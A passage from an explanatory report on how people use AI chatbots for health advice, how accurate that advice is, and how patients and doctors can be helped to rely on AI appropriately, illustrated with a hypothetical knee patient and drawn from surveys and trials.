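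One reply is that a check can protect patients without helping them judge anyone. When a second reader finds a tumour that the first missed on a woman's X-ray, she benefits even if she has never heard of double reading. Such checks could be worth having even if they made the public slightly more suspicious of radiologists. O'Neill's argument is much stronger against measures meant mainly to reassure the public, because those fail if the public can't use them.

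Paterson's case gives some support to both sides. His NHS hospital relied for too long on its own judgement of a respected surgeon, so more external checking might have saved people from harm. But he also went through many formal procedures, and his colleagues and managers already had the evidence against him. Telling his patients about that evidence would have helped more than adding another procedure.

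Joan can apply O'Neill's standard without waiting for a new system. She could ask the surgeon how many of these operations he did last year, how many of those patients needed another operation, and who besides him has seen the figures.

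## What do people do with health advice from AI, and does it help them?

Joan can also ask a chatbot about her knee. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a program that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text. She types in her age and symptoms and asks whether exercises would work as well as surgery. She gets a clear, friendly answer within seconds, and she can ask as many more questions as she likes without annoying anyone.

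About a third of American adults use AI for health information or advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, and 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a lower figure of 25% from a Gallup survey in late 2025.

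A later poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. But doctors and search engines are still more common sources. In KFF's March figures, 80% had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine.

Pew Research Center, which ran the June survey, lists the share of all adults who use chatbots for each reason.

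| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get information about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

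Some people ask AI because they can't easily ask anyone else. In KFF's March poll, 19% of users said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For these people, a chatbot that is often wrong may still be better than nothing. Joan already has two doctors, so she needs to know whether a chatbot adds anything to what they have told her.

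### Asking AI about a doctor's advice

Many people use AI both before and after they see a doctor. Raynes and Maese report that, of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% used it to do their own research before an appointment and 56% to do research after one. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama, told AP that she used AI to understand her lab results after seeing a hormone specialist. In the Pew survey, about two-thirds of people who used chatbots for health had used one to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis.

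These surveys don't separate people who want to understand their doctor from people who doubt the doctor. Some users clearly have doubts. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which reports the same Gallup survey, found that 21% of recent users gave feeling dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past as a reason for using AI. The cancer patients described earlier mostly asked their doctors to check what they had read online, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a doctor's diagnosis may be using it to check the doctor.

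AI may also help patients speak up. Nearly half of users (46%) said it had made them more confident when talking to a provider or asking questions. This could be valuable because many patients keep quiet when they disagree with a doctor. Bobby Mukkamala, the president of the American Medical Association, told AP he loves it when patients arrive with "more evolved questions" after using AI. But confidence helps only if the questions are good, which the survey didn't measure.

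Most recent users (84%) still saw a provider, but 14% said they had skipped a visit because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese estimate that this is 14 million adults. That looks too high, because West Health estimates that just over 66 million have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Nobody knows how many of the people who skipped a visit needed it. Skipping saves everyone time if the problem is a cold but can be fatal if it is a blood clot.

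People are generally pleased with the advice. In the Pew survey, 47% of chatbot health users called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and only 5% unhelpful. However, 11% of recent users in the Gallup survey said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Others may have been satisfied with bad advice without realising it was bad, much as patients gave surgeons high ratings regardless of their death rates.

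### Do people check what AI tells them?

Survey estimates of how many people check health information from AI seem to vary widely. Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that 90% of people who use AI for medical information take steps to check it. Yun and Bickmore's *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 12 of 63 chatbot users had cross-checked the information they received. KFF's March figures fall in between.

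| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck Manuals | 1,285 US users of AI for medical information | Taking any step to check whether the information is legitimate | 90% |
| KFF | 407 US adults who had asked AI about physical health | Later following up with a doctor or other provider | 58% |
| KFF | 234 US adults who had asked AI about mental health | Later following up with a mental health professional | 42% |
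| Yun and Bickmore | 63 chatbot users from several countries | Cross-checking the information | 19% |

These surveys asked about different things. The 90% in the Merck Manuals survey includes anyone who took at least one kind of step, even someone who sometimes clicks on a link in the answer. No single step was very common. About 41% said they talked to a health professional, 39% compared the answer with other websites or AI tools, 37% checked the sources the AI gave, and 32% used academic or medical databases.

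KFF asked whether people followed up with a doctor. Joan would count as following up if she saw her surgeon the next week, even if she never mentioned the chatbot, but not if she instead spent an hour comparing its answer with a good medical website. So the 58% who followed up after asking about physical health include some people who never checked the advice, and the other 42% include some who checked it carefully.

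The surveys are closer on how many people see a professional. In Merck Manuals' survey, 41% ask one to confirm or clarify what the AI told them, and in KFF's, 58% see one afterwards for any reason. We would expect KFF's figure to be higher because it includes visits made for reasons other than checking the advice. Young adults are the least likely to follow up. In KFF's poll, 36% of people aged 18 to 29 had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% of the age group had asked and not followed up, which is more than half of those who asked.

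Yun and Bickmore's figure is the least certain. In May 2024, they surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Even if the 63 chatbot users had been a random sample, the true share who cross-check could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30%. The survey is still useful because it asked the same people about other sources. Search engine users were more likely to cross-check what they found (49%) than chatbot users (19%). They were also more likely to follow the advice (63% compared with 48%), so some chatbot users may have skipped the check because they never meant to act on the answer.

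Those who did check a chatbot's answer mostly used Google or well-known medical websites. None mentioned asking a doctor, although that was the most common way they checked what they found through a search engine.

The sponsor of the Merck Manuals survey may have influenced the choice of question and which number came first in the results. The company publishes medical reference works and offers its own AI search tool, so it benefits if people believe that AI is useful but should be checked against a trusted source. That is a reason to look at the breakdown before quoting the 90% figure, though it doesn't make the figure false.

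Survey results on trust vary similarly. Merck Manuals found that 88% of users trusted AI's medical information, but only 14% trusted it completely. KFF found that 69% of people who had asked AI about physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In the Gallup survey, only 33% trusted it, but that survey let people say they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and another 33% chose that answer.

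All of these surveys also count the people who check answers rather than the answers they check. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot 20 health questions in a year. Ninety of them check two answers each, and the other ten never check. A survey would correctly report that 90% of users check what AI tells them, even though they checked only 180 of 2,000 answers, or 9%.

Self-reports can also be wrong because people forget what they did, or describe what they think a sensible person would do, as did the nurses who said they would refuse a dangerous order. Nor can a survey show whether a check worked, since someone who asks a second chatbot may get the same wrong answer again. To find out whether checking works, researchers have to know how accurate the advice is before they give it to people, then watch what happens.

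### What happened when people asked AI for help

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Doctors wrote ten short scenarios about people with medical problems. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having these problems at home and to say what might be wrong and what they would do, with choices ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

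The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, a control group, used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did on their own.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
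|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either task. On their own, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, so their answers could have helped. They were much worse at judging how urgently someone needed care, so many people would still have received the wrong advice about that even with perfect communication.

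Participants often left out details that the model needed, as a patient might mention a bad headache without saying that it came on suddenly. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only around two-thirds of the conversations. The success rate fell by about as much again when participants used the models' answers. The models often suggested several possible conditions, and people without medical training had to choose between them.

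The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have spotted the inconsistency, because each saw only one answer.

The participants weren't ill, which may have affected the results. Joan can feel exactly where her knee hurts, and she has more reason to describe it carefully than someone paid to imagine it. But a person who is frightened or in pain may describe symptoms less clearly than a calm volunteer. The experiment also compared AI with people's usual sources, not with a doctor, and it doesn't show that AI left anyone worse off than a search engine would have.

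All three models date from 2024, and newer ones give better answers. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) scores models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 doctors. GPT-4o scored 32%, and o3, which OpenAI released about a year later, scored 60%. But these scores measure only what the model writes. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people would do with a model's help, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that users will make better decisions. Researchers would need to run a similar experiment with newer models and real people to find out whether they do.

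### Can people recognise a wrong answer?

In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them. Four doctors then judged the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

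In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In another experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Share who called it valid | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
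| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |

Participants called accurate AI answers valid slightly more often than inaccurate ones, but the difference was too small to be of much use. Someone who judged 560 accurate and 440 inaccurate answers as they did would call 532 of the accurate ones and 383 of the inaccurate ones valid. Of the answers she called valid, 58% would be accurate, compared with 56% of all 1,000.

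Joan's doubts would be more reliable. She would reject only 85 answers, but about two-thirds of them (57) would be inaccurate. So she has good reason to look into an answer that seems wrong to her, and she shouldn't be much reassured when one seems right.

The participants also said they would be about as likely to follow the AI's "low accuracy" answers as the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues conclude that this could lead people to act on harmful advice. The worry is reasonable, but "low accuracy" didn't always mean wrong, since it included answers that most of the doctors had marked "maybe". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have made them harsher. Six other doctors rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers significantly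 lower.

So some of the answers that people were wrong to trust may have been better than their labels suggest. The experiment also used a very old model, and each participant saw a single reply to someone else's question. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot if they come in an otherwise excellent answer.

### Is AI advice as accurate as a doctor's?

*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* cites a review of medical AI in which 88% of the studies reported incorrect or incomplete answers, and nearly half reported unsafe ones. These are percentages of studies, not of answers, so a study that found one mistake in 200 answers would count towards the 88%. A similar study of doctors would probably find some mistakes too. To learn whether Joan should prefer a doctor's advice, we need studies that give doctors and AI the same questions.

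In several such studies, AI did as well as the doctors or better. One is the blind comparison by Shekar and colleagues, who also cite earlier research in which ChatGPT's replies to patients on an online forum were higher in quality and more empathetic than doctors' replies. Both studies used short written replies from doctors who couldn't examine the patient and may have been in a hurry, so they don't show how AI compares with a proper appointment.

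In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), actors playing patients in 159 cases had typed conversations with both AMIE, Google's medical AI, and one of 20 primary care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation. The doctors weren't used to seeing patients by text, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The actors had also learned the details of their cases, while real patients may not know which of their symptoms matter.

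AMIE's success may help to explain the Oxford results. Its designers trained it to question patients as a doctor does, whereas participants in the Oxford study had to decide what to tell the model. The long series of questions in the recorded consultations gave patients little chance to raise their own concerns, but it also meant they didn't have to know which facts were important. A chatbot that asks more questions might therefore help people more than one with more medical knowledge.

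Newer models have made it harder for doctors to improve on AI's written answers. For *HealthBench*, OpenAI asked doctors to write the best replies they could, and showed some of them the models' replies first. These doctors could improve on replies from September 2024 models, but on average not on those from April 2025 models. However, OpenAI designed this test of its own products, and the scoring favors long, thorough answers, which are easier for a language model to produce than for a busy doctor.

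Judging urgency remains a weakness of AI health advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a health service that OpenAI had launched that January. They varied the details of 60 cases written by doctors to get 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. The researchers didn't give human doctors the same test, so the study doesn't show how much better a doctor or a nurse on a helpline would have done.

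On current evidence, a good model can match or beat doctors at answering a written question or suggesting a diagnosis when it has the relevant facts. It is less reliable at deciding who needs help quickly, and it can't bend Joan's knee or feel where it is swollen. It is also unclear how much ordinary users benefit from its abilities. Someone with chest pain should therefore call for help whatever a chatbot says, while someone who wants to understand a scan report risks much less by asking one.

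### AI as a check on the surgeon

Joan's operation isn't urgent and she already has a diagnosis, so a chatbot's main weakness matters less to her. She can use it to check the surgeon's advice, as she might use a second surgeon. This is only as useful as her chance of ending up with the right answer. She may get there much less often than the model would if it had her full medical record.

Suppose the surgeon is right about whether to operate 90% of the time, Joan's conversations with the chatbot give her the right answer 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients like her, the chatbot would disagree with 80 of the surgeon's 100 mistakes, but also with 180 of his 900 correct recommendations. The surgeon would be right in 69% of the disagreements, so Joan shouldn't cancel the operation just because the chatbot advises against it.

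As before, finding an error saves Joan £10,000 and a false alarm costs her £2,000. The check is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × £10,000 − 0.90 × 0.20 × £2,000 = £440, slightly more than the second opinion in the first example, and it costs her almost nothing. But if she leaves out important details and gets the right answer only 60% of the time, the value falls to minus £120, and she would do better not to ask.

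These sums are based on her acting on every alarm. She can make false alarms much less harmful by asking the rheumatologist about the chatbot's objection before she changes her plans. If this cuts the harm of a false alarm to £200 and the surgeon's real errors still come to light, even the 60% check is worth £528, less the cost of the rheumatologist's time. The chatbot would then be no more accurate than Joan's own opinion was in the earlier examples, and she could use it in the same way, to decide when to ask a doctor another question.

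## What helps users follow AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?

A chatbot would help Joan more if she could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The Oxford participants often ignored correct suggestions, while the people who rated answers to HealthTap questions accepted most of the inaccurate ones. Telling everyone to trust AI more might have helped the first group, but it would have made the second easier to mislead. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make people more selective about which AI answers they accept.

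### How to measure appropriate reliance

To find out whether a remedy works, researchers have to count both kinds of mistake. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask a person to answer a question alone, show her the AI's answer, and then let her answer again. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether the AI had changed her mind or she had agreed with it all along. They set aside the questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two rates from the rest:

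relative AI reliance = times she switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ times she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her own correct answer ÷ times she was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose Joan answers 100 yes-or-no questions about knees in this way, and she and the AI disagree at first on 40 of them. The AI is right in 30 of those cases, and she switches to its answer in 24, so her relative AI reliance is 80%. She is right in the other ten and keeps her answer in four, so her relative self-reliance is 40%.

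A single average would hide this difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two such averages that researchers often use. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Joan's is 90%, because she agreed with the AI on 60 questions from the start and switched to its answer on 30 more. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which she switched, and hers is 30 out of 40, or 75%. People with very different judgement could have the same switch fraction as Joan, who looks perfectly calibrated because the AI was right in exactly 75% of the disagreements.

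| | Switches when the AI is right | Holds firm when the AI is wrong | Switch fraction | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 75% | 40 of 40 |
| Joan | 24 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 75% | 28 of 40 |
| A poor judge | 20 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 75% | 20 of 40 |

Joan would have been right 30 times if she had simply followed the AI in every disagreement.

Adding the two rates gives a rough test of how selective someone is. A person who switched in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would score 70% and 30%, for a total of 100%. Any other fixed share gives the same total. Joan's rates add up to 120%, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. A remedy that only makes people more trusting raises one rate and lowers the other by about as much, so the total stays about the same.

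Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it most.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Trust in the AI, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 4.45 |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 4.40 |

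People who saw only the verdict kept their first answer in 71.9% of the cases where the AI was wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could often recognise wrong advice. But they also kept it in about 70% of the cases where the AI was right, so they seem mostly to have stuck with it whatever the AI said. Their rate of keeping their answer when the AI was wrong and their rate of switching when it was right add up to 101.5%, and the total would be 100% if they had switched equally often in both cases. The highlighted words raised the total to about 108%, a small improvement that did not show up in the trust scores.

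Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for observing how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two measures had a correlation of 0.425, so stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

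### What doctors do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias as a problem of attention. People are especially likely to skip a check when they already have a lot to think about, as most doctors do.

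Doctors' training gives them some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

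Language models can have a similar effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got its ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

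That figure averages all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors didn't have to look at the recommendations, although about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In an earlier simulation, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than on their own.

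A good AI makes far fewer errors than the researchers planted. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which an AI that reads tissue samples was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the AI's mistake and became less accurate. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. To estimate how often the system will harm patients, a hospital needs the 0.2% figure. The 10% figure better measures how well pathologists resist the AI's errors, though it leaves out cases they would have got wrong anyway.

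As an AI improves, total harm may fall while people become worse at catching the errors that remain. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) raises this possibility about language models, and reports that 66% of American doctors now use them.

Doctors may also rely less on AI in a busy clinic than in an experiment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. So the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot, but the trial doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

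### Making people think before they look

The simplest remedy is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, something that interrupts quick judgement and makes a person reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to writing with AI, the method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must name another possible diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

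Before chatbots were common, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to delay an AI's suggestion in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

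| Finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think first made them much better at resisting wrong advice, but they still did worse on those questions than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they lost about as much by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that when it was right, people who had to think first answered correctly in roughly 67% of cases, compared with 72% for AI users who didn't have to.

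The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting. People rated the forced versions as more complex. The designs they liked and trusted least also tended to protect them best against wrong advice, which makes such a product harder to sell. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained more than those who don't, so the forced versions may give less help to the people who most need it.

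A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), has since compared the two orders with a language model. The AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone in either order. A doctor might still prefer to go first so that she can see where she and the AI disagree and check those points.

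Joan's habit of writing down her own view first would serve the same purpose with a chatbot.

### Explanations that make checking easier

An AI's explanation could help a user by showing her a mistake or by teaching her enough to see that the AI is right. But it can also just make the AI look competent. By 2023, researchers had run many experiments on explanations, mostly with older AI systems that highlighted words or parts of a picture. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely helped people rely on AI appropriately, and argues that they help when they let a person verify the answer.

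Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier. They asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

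The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the highlighted route followed fewer wrong suggestions and gave more right answers. This fits the theory, because solving a large maze is hard but checking whether a wall crosses the route is easy.

A language model's explanation seldom contains an obvious sign that the answer is wrong. If a chatbot tells Joan that her tear is unlikely to heal because cartilage has a poor blood supply, she needs medical knowledge to judge whether this applies to her tear. The explanation may persuade her without making the answer easier to check.

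In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people follow AI advice more, with no sign that they could better tell when it was right. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

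The form of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases. Some worked alone, and the rest had help from GPT-4 in one of three forms.

| Help from GPT-4 | Gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
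| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, not significant | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses ranked by likelihood | 2.5 points, not significant | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion, even though the list gave them alternatives to consider. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning had the best results, perhaps because they could compare each step with the scan.

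GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each form, and not always the same ones, so the wrong answers in the ranked lists may have been harder to spot. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the form could have made the most difference.

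### Opening the sources

When a chatbot cites a source, readers can check part of its answer against something the chatbot didn't write. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer everyday factual questions. They agreed with its first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong, and they were just as confident when it was wrong.

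The researchers then suggested follow-up messages, such as asking ChatGPT for its sources or telling it to try again. People changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, although repeated answers from the same source are not an independent check.

Checking sources worked better. In 11 cases across the whole study, people answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked its sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until she checked the sources. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

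A larger study of doctors helps explain how sources can mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an AI system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin disease, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

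The doctors switched to correct advice in 64.3% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 64.6%, by Schemmer and colleagues' measure. Both rates depended heavily on what the doctors thought of the sources.

| | Switched when CORA was right | Held firm when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

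Doctors were sensible to judge CORA's answers by the sources. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors thought a source supported its answer, compared with 66% of the others. But when CORA gave a wrong answer with a convincing source, doctors who had the correct answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases.

Doctors were also too suspicious of CORA when no source seemed to help. In those disagreements, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times, but the doctors switched to CORA's answer in only 17 of the 50 cases where it was right. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors who used it.

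Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good sources to answers. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, which could explain part of the pattern. The study also had no group that answered twice without help, so some doctors might have corrected their mistakes on a second look anyway.

Joan can make better use of a source by asking what evidence it would need to contain to support the chatbot's claim. If the chatbot cites a trial to show that exercises work as well as surgery, she should check whether the patients were about her age and had similar tears. A trial of young footballers could be real, reputable and accurately quoted but still have little bearing on her own knee.

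### Stated confidence and warnings

A confidence signal could help people choose which answers to check if it is lower for wrong answers. Suppose an AI gets ten out of 100 questions wrong and marks 20 answers as doubtful, including seven of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 can find seven errors, or about one for every three checks. If she checked all 100, she would find one for every ten checks.

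Telling users how confident an AI is may not be enough to help them decide when to follow it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than people who saw only an explanation.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, whose colour showed the average accuracy rating that three language models from different families gave ChatGPT's recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

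The result makes sense if models from different companies make different mistakes, because the traffic light is then a partly independent check. But the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The overall score also doesn't show whether some doctors rejected correct advice because of a wrong red light.

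A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is likely to help less, because it is the same for every answer and doesn't show users which ones to check. It might still help someone who trusts the AI too much, but it could also lead people to reject good advice.

### Does training help?

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent research suggests doctors benefit more from AI when they have training in it.

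Training can also aim to help people judge their own ability more accurately. *Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial designed to do this and found that people who had overestimated themselves went on to rely on AI more appropriately. But the tutorial could make things worse for people who had underestimated themselves, possibly because their new confidence led them to reject good advice.

Practice with feedback might help users more than general advice. To learn how far to trust her own objections to a chatbot, Joan could record each disagreement and whether she turned out to be right. She would need to record quite a few disagreements, and she would often have to ask a doctor for the correct answer.

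### Losing the skill to check

To resist wrong advice, people must know enough to get the answer right on their own. If using AI weakens their skills, they may become worse at checking it, even with good sources and a traffic-light indicator.

A 2025 study, *Augmentation or erosion?*, raised this concern about colonoscopy. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The study covers 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards, when they worked without it. If the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found one.

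But nobody randomly assigned the doctors to use AI, and the patients before and after were different people. A busier clinic or healthier patients could have caused some of the fall. The study also can't show whether detection would recover after a few months without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports little evidence so far on whether AI improves or weakens these doctors' skills over time.

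AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later work of six doctors, some trained with AI and some without. Those trained with AI did better, but six doctors are too few to be conclusive. The two results could still both be right, because a beginner may learn what to look for from the AI's marks, while an experienced doctor may start to look less carefully.

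The risk is smaller for Joan, who has no skill at reading scans to lose. But she knows how her knee feels, and she might stop paying attention to that if she always asked a chatbot what her symptoms meant.

### What checking costs

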